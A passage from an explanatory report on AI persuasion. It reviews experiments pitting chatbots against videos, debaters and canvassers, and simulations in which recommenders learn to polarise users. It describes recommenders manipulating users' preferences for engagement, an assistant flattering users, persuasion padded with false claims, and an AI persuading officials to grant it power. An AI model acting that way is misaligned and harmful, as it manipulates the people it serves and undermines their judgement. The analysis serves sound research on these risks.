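To test the first step, they tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot. About $200 of advertising on Meta produced 55 conversations. They then offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes.

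Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and that video advertisements cost $100. The chatbot appears cheaper because they assumed that advertisements would keep only 1% of their survey effect in ordinary viewing, while the chatbot would keep its full effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about advertisements. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people from the paid survey site engaged with it more willingly than people from Meta.

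The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises a similar doubt in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AI was most persuasive in long conversations that contained a lot of information, and it remains unclear how often people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

Some canvassing does have lasting effects, which is awkward for the limited-persuasion view. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla, who also found that campaign contact does almost nothing, reported that door-to-door conversations had durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on the training materials from that line of research. Prejudice doesn't come with a candidate's party label, so the canvassing result doesn't contradict the findings on general elections. But it does show that people can change their minds, at least if they are willing to stand at the door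 and talk. The limited-persuasion view is consistent with this if such people are scarce.

Rivals also compete for those people, and they can weaken a message without answering it directly. In the Working America experiments, opponents had no practical way to know which voters the canvassers had visited, so they could not send those voters a reply. The canvassing still failed, which Kalla and Broockman attribute to the voters having already heard from both sides.

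The argument from scarce attention applies more to an outsider, such as a campaign that has to pay for every conversation, than to a system that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and some of them talk about politics. The company behind such a chatbot would not need to buy their attention, and neither would the chatbot itself if it had aims of its own. Chen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them.

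### Larger models and written messages

All the evidence about advertisements and canvassing comes from human persuaders, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive. One reply is that Kalla and Broockman's explanation depends on what voters already know. If people have already heard everything they care to know about two candidates, it makes little difference who repeats it. However, a persuader with something new to say might still succeed, and Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns could develop more effective messages.

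A more direct approach is to test whether more capable AI models are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made an early attempt in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), later published in a journal as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). They had 24 language models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues. They then randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read a message by a model, a message by a human, or nothing, and asked how much they agreed with the position.

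A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. Researchers measure a model's size by its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In this study, the effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so multiplying the size by ten added about 2.9 points:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9

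Increasing a model's size from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters would therefore make it more persuasive by the same amount as increasing it from 70 billion to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. In direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

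A curve like this rises more and more slowly, but it has no maximum. The evidence for a ceiling comes from a second, unplanned analysis, in which the researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the intended side. Once they took this score into account, larger models no longer had a significant advantage. According to Bocconi University, making a model bigger doesn't help much once it can write a solid, relevant argument of 200 words. The strongest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure.

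The researchers put the ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested such training in their 2025 experiments on conversation, and the results supported the warning. According to Simon, a bigger model helped, but this training mattered more. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg adds that the training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That agrees with the earlier finding that size is not decisive, but it weakens the case for a ceiling, because developers have another way to make models more persuasive. It also makes persuasive AI available to people who could not afford to build a large model.

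The word limit may have mattered as well. In the 2026 experiments in which AI beat elite debaters, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words per reply at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If much of an AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply, most of that advantage will not show up in a test that allows one 200-word message. The ceiling that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2024 may therefore be mainly a limit on what anyone can achieve with a short text.

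## The case that systems trained for attention or approval change people without intent

The optimisation view holds that software trained to hold attention or win approval can learn to change people because changed people give it higher scores, even if nobody set out to change them. Campaigns, by contrast, have a candidate to elect, and the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario has a plan to carry out. Scarce attention is perhaps the best argument for a low ceiling on persuasion, but it is less of an obstacle here because people open their feeds and chatbots of their own accord.

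### Stuart Russell's claim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the solution for software that maximises clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find out what each person likes and show them more of it. The passage is quoted at the start of *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Russell argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the software can get more clicks by making people more extreme, and he names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he repeats that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people, but claims only that this "may be contributing" to polarization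 and extremism.

For a system trained to maximise clicks, predictability is useful only if it brings clicks. Someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. The more general claim is that the system does better by moving people into whatever state makes them click most. Mathematics can address whether this could increase clicks, but finding out whether deployed systems do it requires empirical evidence and is much harder.

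### When changing the user pays

Computer scientists often treat recommendation as a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choices in which each choice affects what happens next. At each step the user is in some state, which includes their interests and opinions. The system shows an item and receives a reward, say 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The user then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the item. The system's task is to maximise the expected value of

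r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present item, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later clicks count. With γ = 0, only the present item matters. With γ = 0.95, each click counts for 5% less than the one before it.

This sum counts a click the same way whether the system gets it by finding a better post or by changing the reader. The reader and the available posts are both part of the system's environment, and it can raise its score through either.

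In an invented example, a neutral user has a 30% chance of clicking on a neutral item and a 20% chance of clicking on an outrage item. Each outrage item has a 10% chance of permanently turning them into an outrage user, who clicks on outrage items 60% of the time.

A system that gives the future no weight shows the neutral user neutral items, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. With γ = 0.95, showing neutral items forever is worth

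0.3 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.0 clicks

By the same calculation, someone who is already an outrage user is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.95) = 12 clicks. The value V of showing a neutral user nothing but outrage is therefore

V = 0.2 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × V)

which gives V ≈ 9.2, about half as much again as the neutral strategy.

Showing one outrage item loses the system 0.1 clicks now and has a 10% chance of adding 0.3 clicks to every later item. The expected gain exceeds the loss once all the later items together count for more than three and a third times as much as the present one, which happens when the discount factor γ is above about 0.77. The system only has to plan a handful of posts ahead.

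But the result depends heavily on how easily people change. If only one outrage item in 100 converted a neutral user, constant outrage would be worth 5.3 clicks at γ = 0.95, which is less than 6.0, and the switch would come at about γ = 0.97. The person who opened the forum discussion doubts Russell for a similar reason. They accept that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but think changing people is hard. For today's algorithms, they expect noise, and the gains from showing people what they already like, to swamp any benefit from changing them.

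### What simulated recommenders learned

A real recommender would have to discover such a strategy by learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether one would. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out choices and learns which ones lead to the most reward. Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Its discount factor was 0.999, which means later rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation also included a polarising effect, loosely based on research into social media. Each article from the opposing side made users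 more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

The software learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which hardened their views. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user centrist articles, since nothing it could show would change that user. It used the same phases with users who had not been part of the training.

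The software only had access to counts of what it had shown and what users had clicked, not to their opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why opinions still matter. Both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. Because opinions affect later clicks, software that learns from clicks can learn to change opinions without representing them.

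A much simpler strategy earned about as many clicks. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. The result also means that the system would have lost few clicks by giving up the polarising strategy.

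In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues asked whether developers could predict such changes before releasing a recommender and train it to avoid them. Their simulated users gradually came to prefer what they expected the feed to offer. Users with particular preferences also chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy, much as Russell had suggested.

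The team compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-run engagement. They also trained a version of the long-run system with a penalty for changing users. To calculate the penalty, they scored each user's choices by the preferences the user started with and by those the user would have developed if shown random content, which they call "natural preference shifts". The table shows total scores per session, where higher is better.

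| System | Judged by the user's current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement by driving users towards one region of preferences. Judged by their original preferences, what they chose there had almost no value. The penalty prevented most of this, but it reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though few companies would see it that way.

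A company can't look up its users' true preferences, as Carroll and colleagues could with their simulated users. The researchers therefore also trained the penalised system on a model of users learned from records of past choices. This version's three scores added up to 15.5, compared with 16.1 for the version trained directly on the simulated users.

### Systems that predict only the next click

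Many recommenders don't look ahead. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that recommenders in industry commonly choose items by their predicted chance of brief engagement. In the worked example, such a system has γ = 0 and shows the neutral user neutral items. Russell's argument doesn't seem to apply to it.

Some developers optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that optimising only for immediate engagement could reduce long-term value for users. It describes a recommender trained on early signs of whether people will keep coming back, and reports gains in engagement and retention from long online tests. *Impatient Bandits* describes an audio recommender that forecasts how strong a listening habit a person will form with an item. Such a system is built to change behaviour, although a habit of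 listening to a weekly show is usually harmless.

A system can also end up favoring long-term results when its training rewards only immediate ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which software plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point in the current round but subtracts a full point in the next. Software that maximizes only its current score should always defect, and software trained with a basic method almost always did.

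The researchers then trained many copies in parallel, and at intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round had not changed. Copies that cooperated tended to be in a better position when the scores were taken, so they multiplied. Q-learning, another common method, produced persistent cooperation in three runs out of five even without this copying.

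Krueger and colleagues applied the same selection to a toy news recommender, which they scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. In this simulation, showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who didn't like the top article came back less often. Selection among 20 copies produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of reader. Opinions on a platform can therefore shift without anyone changing their mind, if people who are hard to predict leave.

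A company that runs several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one that retains the most users is doing something similar to copying the best fifth. This is only an analogy, because Krueger and colleagues didn't study companies. If the analogy holds, the company could end up with a feed that retains users by changing them, even if its engineers could truthfully say that their software predicts only the next click.

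People may also change as a by-product. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that maximised immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction as the long-run system, but less strongly. The same can happen in the invented example if a next-click system shows one outrage item in every 100 to keep its estimates up to date. After 1,000 items, a user who started out neutral has seen ten outrage items and has a 65% chance of having become an outrage user (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Once a user has changed, outrage items have the highest predicted click rate, so the system shows little else.

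A ranking can have such effects even if it predicts nothing about individual readers. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied news lists in which articles rose as people clicked on them, first in simulations and then in an experiment with human participants. In one version, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers had largely separate lists, and articles rose much further if readers also highlighted them, which stood in for liking or sharing. Readers with extreme views highlighted more, so their favourite articles climbed, and more moderate readers on the same side then saw and clicked on them. What people read became more extreme and more polarised. The experiment measured only what people read, not whether their opinions changed.

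These by-products support a weaker claim than Russell's. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system exploits its influence only if it would have learned to recommend something different had recommendations not affected later preferences. The forum discussion uses almost the same test. The person who opened it guesses that training would select extreme political content either way, because such content also gets clicks immediately. Users might not notice whether a system changes them through exploitation or by accident, but the two need different remedies. Making a system short-sighted weakens its incentive to change people but does not prevent changes it causes by accident.

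### Simulated users and real people

In all three simulations, the researchers had to assume how content changes people, and their assumptions conflict. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing an article makes a reader more interested in similar ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that a right-wing article makes a left-wing reader more interested in left-wing ones. The best strategy for the software depends on which assumption is true, and for most people both effects may be tiny. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the software would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting is like that. The simulations are good evidence that learning algorithms can find and use an influence on people if one exists and using it increases their reward, but no evidence of how large that influence is in real people.

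Real people may also notice that content is influencing them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled users who know this and respond by consuming less of it. These users could prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still get some value from the platform. This result also comes from a model, and the users in it are unusually self-aware.

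Click records from real users don't settle the question either, because people can start clicking on different things without their tastes changing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender can underestimate someone's interest in a topic and then show it too rarely to correct the estimate. For example, a woman who has always liked opera might have a feed that has never included any. If a temporary promotion shows her a few arias and she clicks on them, the software adds more, even though her taste hasn't changed. Someone who clicks on more and more outrage may likewise have had a taste for it all along. Experiments that alter real feeds and then ask people about their opinions are better evidence.

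### Companions and assistants

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, applies a similar argument to conversation in *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that predates ChatGPT. She agrees with much of the view that persuasion has limited effects, including its evolutionary argument and the poor record of canvassing. However, she points out that persuaders have always had too little personal contact with the people they want to influence. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, and an AI companion or assistant could give everyone that kind of contact for hours a day.

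Barnes imagines an assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, such as everyday practical matters. The user therefore comes to trust it on questions they can't check, and lets it summarise the news. She also imagines a companion that, after some months, has about as much influence on its user as a charismatic and opinionated partner.

This influence can arise without anyone planning it. If developers train an assistant on customers' ratings, it will learn to produce whatever customers rate highly. On contentious subjects, Barnes expects this to be strong arguments for what the user already thinks and weak versions of the arguments against it. Ratings are also cheap to collect, whereas checking whether an explanation is correct takes an expert. She calculates that $100 million would pay participants $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and that they could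 report after each one whether the AI had persuaded them.

This kind of influence could easily go unnoticed. Most persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion, but a flattered user keeps the opinion they started with, even when the evidence should have changed it. Researchers could detect this harm only by comparing flattered users with similar people who got their information elsewhere.

In the longer run, Barnes worries that persuasive AI would help the ideologies that spread most aggressively. People might then keep their children away from any AI that contradicted their beliefs, and society could split into groups that no longer talk to each other. In some of her scenarios, governments deliberately use AI for propaganda, which goes beyond the optimisation view.

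Barnes is far from certain about any of this and calls her probability estimates "very made-up". She gives the companion and the assistant each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans. She gives a 15% chance to an AI that could win a forewarned person's trust in conversation about half the time. She considers the whole threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of AI systems pursuing aims their developers never intended. The part about ratings can be tested, and researchers have since trained language models on user feedback to see what happens.

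### Which changes count as harm

A recommender that changes people does not necessarily harm them. Suppose a video app shows birdwatching clips to a man with no interest in birds, and a year later he spends his weekends birdwatching and is delighted. Judged by his original preferences, the app has made his weekends worse. Suppose the app also turns another man into a political extremist, and he is just as delighted. Asking the two men whether they approve won't distinguish the cases, because the app has also changed what they approve of.

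Neither of Carroll and colleagues' standards solves this. Judging by initial preferences counts the birdwatching as damage. Judging by what the man would have come to like if shown random content is better because it allows for some natural change, but he might never have discovered birds that way. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and intend it to flag cases for a closer look. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to prevent good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds.

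*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem. The usual model rates outcomes by a fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, so the same outcome may be good by their earlier standards and bad by their later ones. The paper compares eight natural definitions of what the AI should aim for and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also lists changeable human preferences among the unsolved problems.

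Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids having to choose between a person's earlier and later selves. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated could show a left-wing reader only honest right-wing articles, and the reader would be free to reject each one. But the software has learned to show these articles because being shown them hardens the reader's views, whether or not the reader clicks, and nobody could discover that by reading them. This bypasses the reader's judgement, so it is manipulation as defined earlier, even though no one intended it. The popularity ranking that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested is harder to classify, because it doesn't select articles for their effect on anyone, and a platform could explain to its readers exactly how it works in two sentences.

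## Whether AI already persuades better than the best humans

Part of the argument for the strong-persuasion view is that an AI could be more persuasive than any human. Researchers can test a limited version of this claim by having people and AI systems argue for the same thing and measuring which are more persuasive. The first such experiments found little difference on average. More recent ones, with newer models and longer conversations, found AI clearly more persuasive, at least in writing.

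### Rough parity up to 2025

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) was an early direct comparison of AI and human persuasion. It used 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each of the 900 American participants argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received a few facts about the person they were debating, including their age, education and political affiliation.

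GPT-4 reliably beat the human opponents only when it had these personal facts. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. The reported figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time is the same result with ties left out (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). Without the personal facts, the odds were 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so GPT-4 may have been no better than a human.

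*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and reported that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them (P = 0.07). The researchers had originally concluded that the facts made the difference. The debates were also an odd test of persuasion, because having to argue for a side tended to make participants more committed to it. They moved away from their opponent's view in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal facts. Part of its success may therefore have been that it kept people from becoming more committed to their own side.

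Participants in those debates earned the same fee however well they argued. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders a bonus when they succeeded. They had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who tried to get them to choose a particular answer. That answer was wrong on roughly half of the questions, selected at random.

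| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised or lowered that score by 12 to 15 points, and human persuaders by about 8. In the more widely reported figures, quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. These figures make the gap look smaller because even a persuader who said nothing would have scored about 50%, since people would have chosen the right answer about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 30% anyway.

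Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that, mostly on the questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently seen through one of these attempts, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader made no measurable difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the earlier point that an AI adviser's influence depends on nobody catching it in a lie. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found no reliable overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although DeepSeek was better at misleading people.

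In the early comparisons, AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debates, the quiz and the 2025 experiments in which Claude did about as well as campaign videos. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

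This is good evidence that the AI systems in those studies had no general advantage, but weak evidence about later ones. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message, which gives an AI no chance to respond to objections. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that conversation suited AI better than single messages, but they warn that this result may not be reliable because their analysis had five predictors and only 12 comparisons.

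### Newer chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, after all three had worked on the same comparison in 2025. They recruited 12,988 people online in August 2025. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

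The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 20.3 percentage points, and the human video raised it by 13.5. Each of the four models did better than the video.

The evidence on a second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the human video, so the researchers took a figure from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. By that estimate, a video would have moved 5.9 people in 100, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

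In November 2025, another 6,157 people took part in an experiment with newer models, which always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 18.7% of people, GPT-5 of 15.6%, Gemini 3 of 14.7% and Grok 4 of 11.8%. The experiment had no human persuaders, so its results don't show how far ahead of people these models were.

These results are useful to a campaign choosing between a video and a chatbot. They are weaker evidence that AI persuades better than people, because a video is over in a minute and can't answer questions. The chatbot in the first experiment wrote 614 words in a typical conversation. A person with as much time and the same chance to reply might have done just as well.

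### Against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which human and AI persuaders used the same chat window. The first three were about ten British policy proposals, and the fourth was about giving to charity.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to experts. The researchers recruited 132 people online without regard to skill, 87 selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 world championship debaters. The debaters chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practiced for about an hour and a half with real participants, and were offered cash bonuses of £1,000. For the third experiment, 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm received the issues a week ahead, earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. Half had held at least 10,000 persuasive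 conversations in their careers.

The AI persuaders were several leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in their 2025 experiments on chatbot persuasion.

In the first experiment, AI moved opinion by 6.0 percentage points more than the debaters did. In the third, it moved opinion by 5.9 points more than the professional canvassers did (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to a control conversation, so the AI's effect was nearly twice theirs.

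A few exceptional persuaders might still have matched the AI without raising their group's average much, so the researchers estimated how much persuaders in the same group differed from each other. The standard deviation was only about 0.7 points, so a persuader better than 97% of their group would move opinion just 1.4 points more than the group's average. These estimates are rough because each debater held only about 18 conversations, but they suggest that no individual human did as well as the AI, which moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments.

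The results also raise a problem for one premise of the strong-persuasion view, that people differ greatly in persuasive skill. People seem to differ little in this skill, at least in a text chat with a stranger. Since the AI did much better than all the humans, they may have performed alike because the same thing was holding them all back, rather than because persuasion leaves little room for talent.

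Before the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters could use it to practise against the AI, review how persuasive their past conversations had been, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

### Changing opponents' minds

The strong-persuasion view is mainly about hostile people, so its supporters might cite the finding, mentioned earlier, that 48% of initial opponents supported the proposal after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. Across all the human groups, the AI's advantage was 16.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 12.9 to 20.1).

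About half of the opponents changed sides, which is strong evidence that disagreement alone does not protect people from an AI's arguments. Far fewer would have switched if people could ignore whatever they didn't want to hear, as a crude version of the limited-persuasion view might imply.

But opposing a policy is different from being hostile to the persuader. Someone who rated a proposal 45 out of 100 counted as an opponent, but needed to move only a few points to become a supporter. The participants had also chosen to take part, earned about £12 an hour, and had no particular reason to distrust the stranger they were chatting with. If an AI tried to persuade an official to give it more power, the official would know the AI's goal and could lose their job by agreeing. Even in these experiments, where the participants were much easier targets, 52% did not end up on the AI's side.

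### Where the advantage comes from

AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted its messages to human length and speed. The last column of the table shows how far each persuader fell behind the unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a reply | Percentage points behind AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
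| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI restricted to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters suggests that AI's lead has little to do with understanding people more deeply or with better wording, because a restricted AI should have kept those advantages. The result also helps explain why GPT-4 did no better than humans in the early debates without personal facts. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

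The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion further, and the number of claims explained 89% of the difference between groups. After the researchers accounted for the number of claims, AI no longer had a clear advantage over humans.

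The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information. This resembles the borderline case described earlier, since people could check all 37 claims, but hardly anyone would during a 14-minute chat. An AI that deliberately included false claims would be manipulating people, and they probably wouldn't notice.

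If the number of claims is what matters, the AI's advantage may be hard to extend by adding more of them. In these experiments, roughly tripling the number of claims went with a gain of about four points. The relationship is logarithmic, so gaining another four points would require tripling the number again, to about 110. Six replies of 294 words already take an average reader around seven minutes, and six replies three times as long would take more than 20. An AI would soon reach the limit of what people can or will read.

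The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, though. The researchers did not assign it at random, and restricting the AI's replies also limited what else they could contain, such as sympathy and answers to objections. In Chen and colleagues' November 2025 experiment, nearly the same instruction to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 people in 100. In 4,790 of the experiment's conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. However, this measure came from another language model's ratings of how prominent the evidence was, not counts of claims.

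Liu and colleagues suggested a different explanation after their quiz experiment. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", than human persuaders did, and this partly accounted for its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for the same pattern but found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans. A confident tone may help on a quiz, where one answer is correct and the persuader might know it, but it can't explain AI's lead on policy questions.

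The restricted AI's results also suggest that the main comparison may have been unfair to humans. To prevent cheating, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't begin typing until their partner had replied. A professional who answers the same objections every day would normally have prepared answers to paste. With those, a canvasser might supply many more facts per minute, and the AI's lead might shrink.

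### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested behaviour instead of attitudes and chose a cause the human persuaders knew well. The canvassing firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, and 2,888 participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

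Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Talking to the AI made people more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This result makes it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as mere talk, but it is less clear that AI is a better fundraiser in general. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, which an earlier experiment had shown to work, so it had the benefit of research as well as its own abilities. The canvassers worked in a chat window, while canvassing usually takes place face to face. Participants were also giving away part of a pound they had just received, and someone who gives up 50 pence of a bonus may not agree to a monthly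 payment from their salary.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the same policy questions a second time, after a median of ten months. The table compares their opinions with those of the control group at both times.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
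|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The remaining effect was small but still distinguishable from zero, and the AI was still ahead of the humans by 1.5 points. The researchers argue that a lasting effect is hard to explain if participants had only been telling them what they wanted to hear. They had not preregistered this analysis, so an effect this close to zero should be treated with some caution.

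The fourth experiment found no such lasting effect on donations. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later and decided again how much to give, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on their decision.

The decline matters more for some uses of persuasion than for others. A fundraiser needs a person to agree only once, and the charity already has the money by the time the effect fades. An AI that needed someone to approve a single request would also need only a brief effect. A campaign that speaks to a voter in the spring needs the effect to last until the autumn, and would probably have to keep talking to them. None of these experiments had people talk to an AI about the same issue repeatedly over several months, so they can't show whether repetition would maintain the effect or people would get tired of it.

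### What "superhuman" means here

These AI systems can fairly be called superhuman in a narrow sense, because in text conversations with strangers they were more persuasive, on average, than every group of humans that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The advantage held in 45 of the 49 participant subgroups they examined. It does not depend on a weak comparison group, a criticism that could be made of some earlier results.

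Some people might still be more persuasive than AI. The researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. They also paired strangers with each other, whereas much persuasion in ordinary life comes from people we know. An AI that beats a champion debater on hospital funding may be less persuasive than the listener's sister, who is a nurse.

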